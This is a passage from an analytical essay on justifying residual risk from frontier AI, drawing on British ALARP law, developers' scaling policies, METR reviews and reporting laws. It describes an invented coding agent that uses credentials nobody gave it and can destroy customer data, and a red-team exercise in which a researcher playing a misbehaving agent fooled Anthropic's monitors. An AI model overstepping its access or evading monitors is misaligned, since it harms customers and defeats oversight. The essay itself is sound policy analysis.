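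Critics' deeper worry is that a company can decide first and calculate afterwards. It can adjust several numbers, and small choices can change the result. Suppose the full team of reviewers would also save the invented developer £500,000 a year in investigations. If the developer subtracts the saving from the cost, the ratio of cost to benefit is 3.3, which is above a factor of 3, so it need not hire them. If it adds the saving to the benefit, the ratio is 2.8 and it must hire them. HSE prefers the first method and notes that the second favours safety, but a reader who saw only the final ratio could not tell which one the developer had used.

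A company that considers measures late has still more room to reject them. The 61508 Association's chair writes in the foreword to its guide that hazardous industries typically treat ALARP as a "tick-box" exercise at the end of a project. By then the design is fixed and every change is expensive, so a measure that would have been cheap at the start can look grossly disproportionate. Feakins and colleagues criticise most AI safety cases on similar grounds, for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Keeping stray credentials out of the invented agent's reach costs much less before customers have built their systems around the agent.

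The best protection against manipulation is to fix the disproportion factor, the value of each harm and the choice between central and upper estimates before costing any measure. Manipulation is still possible, but a developer that wants a particular answer then has to commit to its assumptions before it knows which ones will produce that answer. A developer should consider measures both when it plans a model and when it releases one. HSE expects duty holders to vary the inputs and show how the answer changes, especially when they use the calculation to reject a measure.

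### When the harm could be catastrophic

The test works for the invented agent because the loss of a database can be given a monetary value. It is much harder to apply to catastrophic risks. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". Any measure that reduced that chance at all would then have an infinite benefit, and no cost could be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to adopt every such measure, including never deploying the model.

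Feakins and colleagues think that ALARP eases this problem, because the person responsible for a risk may decide that limiting it further would be grossly disproportionate. Arithmetically, no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so their reply works only if the developer gives the harm a finite value or weighs the measure by judgement rather than calculation. HSE allows the second approach and uses it for most decisions.

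Putting a finite value on extinction doesn't help much either. At HSE's value for a death, the deaths of 8 billion people would come to about £18 quadrillion, without counting future generations. With a factor of 10, a measure that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would justify spending about £180 billion, and one that cut it by one in a billion would justify £180 million. No test of a model can show which of these reductions a measure achieves, so a developer could defend almost any decision by choosing the probability.

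One reply is that the cost test applies only to risks that the duty holder has already shown to be below an outright limit. A developer that can't show this for a catastrophic risk can't make an ALARP argument, however expensive its next safeguard would be. This removes the temptation to accept a possible catastrophe to protect a quarter's revenue. But the developer must then show that the risk is below the limit, which it can't do by measurement when the tolerable probability is very low.

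Where the precautionary principle applies, HSE does not let duty holders rule out a measure on the basis of an uncertain cost-benefit calculation, and inspectors expect them to adopt measures that look reasonable on their face. UKOPA tells its members to do the same when they can't assess a measure's benefit well enough.

Precaution has no stopping point, because there is always another plausible safeguard to add. Developers can at least rank safeguards without putting a monetary value on the catastrophe. If one safeguard would halve a given risk for £10 million and another would cut the same risk by a tenth for the same money, the first is the better choice whether the catastrophe would cost a billion pounds or a quadrillion, because that value multiplies both benefits equally. The developer could publish the ranked list and mark where it stopped. Critics could then argue about whether to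 add the next safeguard on the list, which is far easier to resolve than how much money human extinction would cost.

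## Justifying a risk by its benefits or by what competitors do

A developer that has applied the gross disproportion test can argue that no further measure is reasonably practicable. Developers also defend their risks in two other ways. They argue that the benefits of their work outweigh the risk, or that competitors would cause the same risk anyway. The three arguments answer different questions, and British safety law gives each a different place:

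| Justification | Question it answers | Place in the British framework |
|---|---|---|
| No further measure is reasonably practicable | Has the duty holder done enough? | The duty holder must show this for any risk below the limit |
| The benefits outweigh the risk | Why should anyone run this risk at all? | Helps explain why society tolerates an activity, but does not excuse leaving out a practicable measure |
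| Others would cause the risk anyway | How much difference does this developer make? | No recognised place as a defence |

### What benefits can justify

Benefits matter when society decides whether to tolerate an activity at all. The gross disproportion test applies to one safeguard at a time, so it doesn't include the value of the whole activity.

The invented coding agent shows why. It earns its developer £300 million a year, and each serious loss of data costs £5 million. Without the monitor and the access check, all 100 daily attempts to use stray credentials would succeed. If one in 1,000 caused a serious loss, there would be about 36.5 such losses a year, costing £183 million. The profit alone would still exceed the harm by more than £100 million. A developer that only had to show that benefits exceed harm could therefore sell the agent with both safeguards switched off.

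British radiation law separates the decision about whether a risk is worth taking from the duty to reduce it. Under the Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004, a minister decides whether the benefits of a new type of practice outweigh the harm to health. In 2010 the energy secretary approved two reactor designs in this way, after an application from the nuclear industry's trade association. Operators still had to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably practicable.

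### Absolute and marginal risk

The argument about competitors depends on the distinction between absolute risk, the whole risk an activity carries, and marginal risk, the part it adds to what others already cause. Suppose the invented agent's customers would otherwise use a rival's agent, which would cause 0.6 serious losses a year on the same work. Before the developer hires its reviewers, its own agent has an absolute risk of 0.66 losses a year, so its marginal risk is 0.06.

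The reviewers would prevent 0.33 losses a year however the rival's agent behaves, so the developer would be wrong to reject them by weighing their cost of £6 million a year against only 0.06 losses. Marginal risk helps in judging whether releasing the agent makes the world more dangerous, but it is much less useful for deciding which safeguards the agent should have.

If a safeguard would drive customers away, that does matter when deciding whether to use it. Suppose the rival's agent were much worse and would cause 2 losses a year. If the reviewers' delays made more than about a fifth of customers switch to it, hiring the reviewers would increase total losses.

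A British duty holder probably couldn't use this argument. HSE counts the danger that a safeguard creates elsewhere only to the extent that the duty holder controls it, and no company controls its rivals. The law can be this strict partly because it also binds domestic competitors, so a chemical company that wins business by neglecting safety is breaking the same law. Frontier AI developers have no equivalent shared duty, so they have more reason to worry about careless rivals.

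### Anthropic's change of policy

Because of that worry, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's promise to keep its absolute risk acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that the overall risk depends on every developer. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

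In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. The US federal government had done little about AI safety. One company alone might also be unable to achieve some of the protections required at higher levels. RAND, a research institute, had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future requirements to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

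The old promise was less firm than it looked. GovAI points out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. The second version extended this exception to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Many people had still understood the promise as binding. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy would prevent the company from going back on its commitments. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied that he had always expected fundamental changes and that his earlier writing had discussed exceptions of this kind. He wrote in the post that one original aim was to make developers work urgently on safeguards, and that the commitments didn't have to be ironclad to do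 this, as long as missing them would be embarrassing.

Version 3 replaces the general promise with three narrower ones, which depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
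- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" means the model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. None of the three promises covers a close race against a careless competitor, the situation that prompted the change. An amendment in April clarified that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances too. In the current text, from July, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which doesn't oblige it to pause.

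### Reporting both risks

Anthropic still requires its risk reports to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Thezvi uses "you should see the other guy" to sum up the excuse that might otherwise hide such a risk.

However, Anthropic has used "absolute" in two senses. In the policy, the absolute risk from a particular threat is the risk that remains after Anthropic's own safeguards. In the February risk report, it is the risk that the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Suppose each of five similar developers had a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a disaster. The absolute risk would be 1 in 10,000 in the first sense and about 1 in 2,000 in the second. Both figures are useful, but a report should state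 which one it gives.

The policy adds requirements when Anthropic relies on marginal risk. If the company finds that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead "based partly" on its own small contribution, the risk report must cover four more subjects:

- how Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors';
- how that comparison affected the assessment;
- what benefits come from keeping its models or advancing them;
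- what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

When marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that elects most of the board, must both explicitly approve the risk report. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report and then inform the board and the trust.

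This is a sensible safeguard because it stops executives from relying on the most tempting argument without others' approval. But a decision that rests partly on marginal risk, though not to a major extent, needs only the extra analysis, not the extra approval. Anthropic also judges for itself whether either requirement applies. It would be simpler to require both approvals whenever a report uses the argument at all.

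The February report was not a test of these rules, because Anthropic rated all four of its catastrophic risks low or very low. For example, it believed that both the marginal and the absolute risk from novel chemical and biological weapons were low. A developer needs to argue from competitors' conduct only when the absolute risk is too high to defend by itself.

### "A societal cost-benefit test"

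Anthropic also had to explain in the February report whether benefits justified the risks, and it did so in a few sentences. It believed that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low and these activities kept the company in a position to do beneficial work.

The report groups that work under three headings. Anthropic puts extra effort into especially beneficial uses of AI, for example by giving nonprofits discounts of 70–75% and providing tools for searching scientific literature, which more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. It develops safety practices that other companies can copy, including a widely used training method called Constitutional AI. It also informs the public and policymakers about AI, for example by publishing data on AI's effect on jobs and by supporting SB 53, a California law on frontier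 AI.

Anthropic was right to count only benefits beyond those of the industry as a whole. A developer that discounts its risks because rivals would cause them anyway must discount its benefits for the same reason. If a rival's model would have found the same drug a month later, the benefit is having the drug a month earlier.

Even so, the evidence shows that Anthropic does useful things, but it falls far short of showing that they outweigh its risks. The report does not put a value on the benefits, estimate how much of the work would happen if Anthropic left the frontier, or name a level of risk at which the finding would change. The finding also depends heavily on the low risk ratings. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that one of these ratings rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees. Anthropic acknowledges that it may have to rely more on the discussion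 of benefits as risks rise.

The report's largest caveat is that Anthropic may speed up AI development elsewhere. Competitors can train their models on Claude's outputs, learn from leaked ideas, or attract investment because Anthropic has shown that the business is profitable. Anthropic isn't sure whether faster development is good or bad overall. It could leave less time for safety research and regulation, but it could also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. This uncertainty could be larger than all the listed benefits, and the report doesn't resolve it.

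In one place, Anthropic used benefits to justify a risk in a way that the British framework would probably not allow. It had not extended its strongest misuse safeguards to every use of its models that might help produce novel weapons. It said that doing so could hold back beneficial research in the life sciences, and that it was unclear whether any way of making the risk very low would pass a societal cost-benefit test. The British approach wouldn't count inconvenience to outside researchers against a safeguard, but it might count delays to treatments, because they endanger patients. Anthropic would still have to show that narrower measures, such as exemptions for vetted researchers, were not reasonably practicable. Under its policy, Anthropic does plan to extend the safeguards to the most likely routes to such weapons once its models cross the relevant threshold.

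Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic reached the same overall verdict in August but acknowledged that the balance could shift as its systems became more capable. By then the company had raised its rating for misalignment and disclosed several failures in its safety processes. A reader can't tell how much these changes narrowed the margin, because Anthropic has never stated how wide it was.

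### Competitor clauses elsewhere

Other developers also take competitors' actions into account. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements for a type of dangerous capability if another developer releases a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announces the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

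Under Google's current framework, one factor in judging residual risk is what comparable public models allow. A February 2025 version went further and said that Google's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

The thresholds in Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If existing tools already make the attack possible, a new model that does the same may not meet the threshold.

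| Developer | What a competitor's conduct can change | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether it delays, and how it justifies going ahead | Board and trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI | The safeguards it requires for a type of capability | Public announcement, and safeguards stronger than the competitor's |
| Google | Whether it finds a residual risk acceptable | The comparison is one factor among several |
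| Meta | Whether a model reaches the most serious threshold | The model must not uniquely enable an attack |

OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to check, because the company must announce when it invokes the clause. Meta's is the hardest to notice when it is used, because a competitor's release can change how Meta classifies a model without Meta having to declare an exception.

### The case for marginal risk

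The main argument for judging models by their marginal risk is that a decision should depend on the difference it makes. If a library already holds a piece of information, a model that refuses to repeat it protects nobody. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied this argument to models whose weights anyone can download. They argued that researchers should compare what people can do with such a model to what they can already do with existing technology, including web search. Without that comparison, researchers can blame the model for a danger that already existed.

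Anthropic goes further, arguing that a careful developer can increase the total risk by stopping. Events in August 2026 give this some support. OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra, Anthropic had not committed to pausing, and an analyst told Axios that Anthropic would most likely reach artificial general intelligence first as a result. If the analyst is right, a company that slows down loses ground to one that carries on.

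But delays have also hurt developers less than the argument suggests. OpenAI paused training runs for two weeks after its security incident, and thezvi remarks that "we did not lose to China". It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released a successor within weeks of the abandoned launch date. These short delays are weak evidence about a halt of a year or more, but they do show that a developer can't assume every delay would give the lead to someone worse.

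GovAI makes a different argument for the new policy, based on honesty. If Anthropic had kept its promise and then used the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. GovAI would rather a company openly admit that it may go ahead despite a high absolute risk. But GovAI also thinks that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and notes that a pause would have sent a much stronger warning than a risk report can.

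### The ratchet

Marginal risk is a poor limit because small increases compound. Suppose each developer may release a model as long as the total risk ends up no more than 10% above the level that the previous developer accepted. Starting from 100, five developers in turn would take the total to 110, 121, 133, 146 and 161:

1.1^5 ≈ 1.61

Total risk has risen by 61%, although each developer raised it by only 10%. If each releases a second model under the same rule, the total rise will be 159%, even though every developer has followed the rule and no single decision looks reckless.

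A fixed baseline stops the compounding. If all five had to measure from the original 100, the total could never exceed 110, though they would have to agree on how to share the 10. Since an amendment in May, Anthropic has used a fixed baseline for one threshold, which is whether a model can replace scarce expertise in novel weapons. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a competitor's release in 2026 can't make the next model look harmless.

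OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay stronger than the competitor's also limits how far developers can lower their safeguards in response to each other. Developers with such a clause could weaken their safeguards towards a careless rival's level but not below it, although the weakest developer would still set the level that the others approach.

Marginal reasoning can also leave a risk out of every developer's report. Suppose two developers release models that give criminals the same dangerous help. Neither model adds to what the other already provides, so both developers report a marginal risk of zero, even though withdrawing both models would remove the danger. Developers would disclose this danger if they also reported absolute risk.

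Even when the baseline is fixed, its level of risk is uncertain. Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but some of those risks are avoidable, and Anthropic is partly responsible for some of them. Anthropic lists ways it speeds up other developers. Thezvi adds that companies push harder when they are behind, and thinks this has affected OpenAI in particular. A developer also knows little about its rivals' unreleased models and private safeguards. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which of its competitor scenarios applies.

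Marginal risk is still relevant to a release decision. But given these objections, a developer should report it beside the absolute risk, measure it against a baseline with a fixed date, and not use it to refuse a safeguard that it could practicably adopt. GovAI adds that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation that binds everyone. Karnofsky answers that political support for slowing AI has fallen well short of what he hoped for.

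### Who gains and who bears the risk

Comparing total benefits with total harm leaves out who benefits and who is harmed. The hypothetical developer profits from its agent, while a hospital's patients may bear the harm. Catastrophic risks extend even to people in countries where the developer sells nothing.

The developer is also a poor judge of its own benefits. Thezvi writes of Anthropic's favourable verdict, "Obviously they cannot be objective about this", although he sees merit in several of the benefits the company claims. A commenter on Karnofsky's post was surprised that so few people had mentioned the fortunes that Anthropic's leaders stood to make when the company went public. Having a stake in the answer doesn't make the company wrong, and nobody outside knows its work as well, but the people judging the benefits would have lost a lot by reaching the opposite conclusion.

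A developer can make its judgment that a risk is justified more credible by stating in advance what level of risk would reverse it. It can also ask whether it would accept the same argument from the competitor it trusts least. Every frontier developer can claim that it is safer than the alternative and does more good with its position, and if each accepts its own claim, none ever has a reason to stop.

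A more demanding test for ordinary losses is whether the developer will compensate the people it harms. With reviewers in place, the invented agent causes an expected £1.65 million of serious harm a year. A developer earning £300 million could pay that in full, including to its customers' clients, and if it refused, its claim that everyone benefits would be hard to believe. Nobody could pay compensation after a global catastrophe, so a public authority should decide whether the benefits justify that kind of risk, as it does for a new type of nuclear reactor.

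## Writing the statement, having it checked and keeping it current

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Specialists need that much detail, but directors, customers and regulators also need a one-page summary of how much risk remains, why the developer accepted it and what would change the decision. Writing the summary also tests the analysis, because a developer that can't complete part of it has probably skipped a step.

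### A one-page statement for the invented agent

The statement below is for the invented coding agent, after its developer has hired people to approve deletions that the agent attempts with newly used credentials. The figures come from the earlier calculations. The dates, the survey of backups and the plan for a second credential list are also invented.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Event and unit | A task in which the agent uses a credential that nobody gave it for that task. A serious loss is a permanent loss of customer data. |
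| Scope | Version 1 of the agent, in all five products and inside the company, at 1 million tasks a day. |
| Limit | At most one expected serious loss a year from all copies combined. The company published this limit on 1 September 2026, before testing began. |
| Safeguards counted | Training against the behaviour. A monitor and an access check, which together miss 1.8% of attempts. Reviewers, who should halve serious losses. |
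| Central estimate | 3 events in 30,000 test tasks, or 100 a day. With all safeguards on, 0.33 serious losses a year. |
| Upper bound | 258 events a day and 0.85 serious losses a year (95% confidence, sampling error only). |
| Doubts outside these figures | If the agent always suspects a test and then misbehaves a fifth as often, expect 1.6 losses a year. If 1 in 100 attempts that pass the monitor and access check could destroy data, and not 1 in 1,000 as assumed, expect 3.3. The estimate omits data loss by other routes. |
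| Measures rejected | Human approval of every new credential: £100 million a year, 34 times its benefit (13 times at the upper bound). No release: £300 million a year, 91 times its benefit (35 times). The company adopts any measure that costs up to 10 times its benefit. |
| Measure planned | A separate credential list for the access check, by 1 March 2027. The estimate does not count it. |
| Decision | Release to 1% of traffic for four weeks. Full release only if the trial shows 31 events or fewer, and a survey of customers' backups shows that at most 1 in 500 such attempts could destroy data. |
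| Accepted by | The chief executive, on 1 December 2026, after reading the full list of measures. |
| Reopen if | The trial or survey fails, a serious loss occurs, a safeguard stops working, the model or its uses change, or a rejected measure becomes much cheaper. Expires on 1 June 2027. |

### Where such statements go wrong

The most common fault is describing the event too vaguely. A developer that wrote "unsafe actions are rare" could later decide to count only the actions that did damage. The limit also needs a publication date, so that readers can tell if the developer changes it later.

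Developers should also count only the safeguards they already have. A separate list for the access check could cut expected losses from 0.33 to about 0.18 a year, but the right figure is 0.33 until engineers have installed and tested it.

An accurate sentence can still mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The invented developer could likewise write "less than one serious loss a year", which would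 be true of both 0.33 and 0.99.

A general remark that all estimates are uncertain gives readers nothing to check. The statement quantifies two doubts, either of which would put the agent over its limit if it proved correct, so the chief executive approved only a trial. Even in the extreme case of 2,500 events a day at full scale, a four-week trial at 1% of traffic would carry less than a 1% chance of a serious loss.

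The trial can't settle both doubts, however. At the estimated rate it would produce 28 events, of which an average of about 0.5 would get past the monitor and the access check. That is too few to show whether 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 such attempts destroys data, so the developer also has to survey its customers' backups. The threshold of 1 in 500 comes from the limit. If the agent only just passes the trial, the reviewers keep expected losses to about 0.5 a year, so the harm assumption could be wrong by a factor of two without expected losses exceeding the limit.

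A list of rejected measures can mislead if it contains only extravagant ones. Few people would dispute the two rejections in the statement, so a reviewer should ask which cheaper options the developer considered. The reviewer should also ask who accepted the risk, because a safety team could have written "The company accepts this risk" without any director reading it.

### What a regulator adds

The invented developer wrote and approved its own statement. British law requires an outside check in the most dangerous industries. Under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, the operator of a large chemical site must send a safety report to the authorities before it builds the site and again before it starts work there. It may not start until it has received their conclusions. If its measures for preventing a major accident are seriously deficient, the authorities must prohibit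 the operation. Offshore, an operator may not run an oil or gas platform until HSE has accepted its safety case.

The operator of a chemical site must also review its report at least every five years, and sooner if new facts or technical knowledge justify it. It must revise the report before any change to the site that could significantly affect the danger of a major accident.

A regulator with these powers changes how operators write the document. The inspector can read confidential material, has seen other companies' reports, and can ask questions that the operator would prefer to avoid but must answer before starting work. The method depends on inspectors who understand the technology, but few governments have many people who understand frontier AI as well as its developers do.

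### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can satisfy every procedure and still miss the danger. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The aircraft's design had put fuel and the pipe close together for decades.

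BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 with a team at the Ministry of Defence. Haddon-Cave called it the best opportunity to find the flaw. But most of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and they ended up documenting what they already believed. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The defence company QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, supported the result without having read BAE's reports.

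Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases". He wanted them to be short, easy to understand, proportionate to the risk, and written by the people who run the system. He criticised the habit of setting out to argue that a system was safe when the purpose was to find out whether it was.

AI developers can make the same error. The claim that "millions of people have used the model without a catastrophe" repeats the Nimrod argument with a much shorter record. Such a record is good evidence about frequent harms but weak evidence about rare ones, and nobody could tell from the Nimrod's 30-year record that the next flight might be different. One way to detect a foregone conclusion is to ask what the analysis changed. In the invented case, it led the developer to hire reviewers and run a trial instead of a full release. If an assessment changed no decisions, either the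 product was already very safe or nobody looked hard for risks.

QinetiQ's role also shows that an independent review adds nothing if the reviewer doesn't examine the evidence. For AI, the reviewer's access to that evidence therefore matters as much as who the reviewer is.

### Outside review of AI risk reports

METR has reviewed more of Anthropic's risk reports than any other outside body whose work is public, and the terms of its reviews have changed considerably in a year. Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts in October 2025 for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It shared an unredacted report again the following spring for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), so METR could judge what the public version left out.

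Those reviews started from the developer's own argument, but in a pilot exercise in early 2026, METR itself assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might slip out of control. METR did not need the companies' approval for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but they could redact it or withdraw from the exercise without public notice. A right to withdraw silently could bias a series of such reports, since the companies with the worst results have the most reason to leave.

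Closer access produced evidence that no one could have found by reading a document. METR's June 2026 progress report describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Reassuringly, the researcher also found that the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they might cover a model's. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors as the researcher did.

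Access was much more limited for the pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR's September 2026 summary lists scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with one staff member and ten working days of testing. METR drafted the text for the system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR then approved the final version, so readers cannot easily tell which words are METR's and which are Anthropic's.

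In October, Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of the August report's misalignment section under terms that let Anthropic veto or redact the whole text. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers said its comments had not changed any of their conclusions. The veto still matters, because if Anthropic had blocked a harsher review, the public would probably not have known that it existed.

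Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its results. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

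The first results appeared on 5 November. METR could now disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

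That is a legitimate reason, because publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the risk. The redactions still leave the public with little means of checking METR's conclusions, especially as METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A regulator could reduce it further by reading the unredacted version, as HSE's inspectors do.

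### METR's approach and its independence

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks outside groups should mainly produce new evidence, because she considers companies' claims about losing control of AI too general to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. That would let other companies copy a safety technique in enough detail to test it, let scientists who don't profit from faster progress join the debate, and let readers judge whether an evaluator was competent and impartial.

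She accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's report on the breach of Hugging Face, for example, described its methods but not its prompts or code. The November assessment fell much further short of her standard.

An assessor's independence depends on its funding as well as its access. METR is funded mainly by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it uses a large amount of free computing from the companies it assesses, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them, though much less than a fee would. METR also needs the companies' permission for access, regardless of who funds it.

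Anthropic also had a copy of Mythos 5 review the August report, with access to internal messages, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A model can search far more material than six visitors can. But Mythos 5 was one of the models whose risk the report assessed, so its approval should count for very little. Any specific error it found would still be worth checking.

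### Whether developers act on the findings

Even a well-informed review doesn't reduce risk unless someone acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It counted 179 findings of significant risk in identifiable models or developers. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate.

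The figure is an upper bound on how often companies ignored a finding, because some probably fixed problems quietly and the researchers counted a response only if the company publicly credited it to the finding. Even so, readers usually can't find out whether a given problem still exists. Governments did little to make up for this. Of 211 findings the researchers could track, 40 led to a documented policy response, and only one of those responses was binding.

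The researchers recommend formal rules for response, repair and follow-up, like those that cover food, drugs and transport. A developer can adopt a simple version without waiting for a law. Alongside its statement, it can publish each outside finding, the action it took or its reason for taking none, the date, and the name of the outsider who checked the repair. Under the gross disproportion test, merely disagreeing with a finding would not justify taking no action, but showing that the repair would cost 34 times its benefit could.

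### What the law requires developers to report

California was the first US state to make frontier developers report on catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's. Europe asks developers for a fuller argument. The White House has obtained promises about auditors.

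| Instrument | What the developer must provide | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a summary of catastrophic risk assessments for each new model, a confidential summary of risks from internal use, and incident reports | Internal-use summaries normally every three months. Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
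| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework and incident reports | Incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | A model report that justifies accepting the model's large-scale risks | By the time the model goes on the market, with later updates | Voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act |
| White House accord | An external auditor, an internal safety team and a plan for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |

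SB 53 places most of these duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53's purpose as gathering evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies gain some power to check them. The law therefore sets no limit on risk and does not require a developer to show that further safeguards would be impracticable. The invented agent's statement contains more than the law requires.

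The EU model report's contents come closest to the statement's. In the report, a developer that follows the code must justify the risk and describe its safety margins, the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and how it decided to go ahead. It sends the report to the European Commission's AI Office, generally without redactions, so an official can read what the public can't. The main difference from a British offshore safety case is that the AI Office does not have to approve the report before release.

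The American promise to hire auditors is part of a set of voluntary pledges, though it is often taken for a legal requirement. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to the deadlines with the administration's AI task force. By 31 January 2027 they should also have minimum internal standards for their controls, and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring them by signing a contract.

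A Californian bill, the Assure Act, may turn part of this into law. It would put outside auditors inside major developers and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 7 December).

Supporters compare such auditors to accountants. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, expects them in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* to verify safety procedures and legal compliance as accounting firms verify accounts. The comparison works for checking facts such as whether the monitor was on, but less well for judging whether a risk is "very low", because accountants have agreed standards for what counts as profit and there are none for misalignment. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*,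 adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. For now, auditors should therefore report separately on whether the developer followed its own rules and whether those rules are good enough.

### When to revise the statement

A statement of residual risk describes a particular model with particular safeguards, and both can change within weeks. Five kinds of event should reopen it before its expiry date:

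| Trigger | Why it matters | What the invented developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or new use | The old test covered different behaviour or different tasks | Repeat the test on new tasks before release |
| An incident | It may show that an estimate or an assumption was wrong | Trace the loss through each safeguard and recalculate |
| A failed safeguard | The published figure assumed that the safeguard was working | Stop the affected product or restore the safeguard, then recalculate past risk |
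| A saturated test | When models reach the top score, the test can no longer show how much more they can do | Find a harder test and lower its confidence meanwhile |
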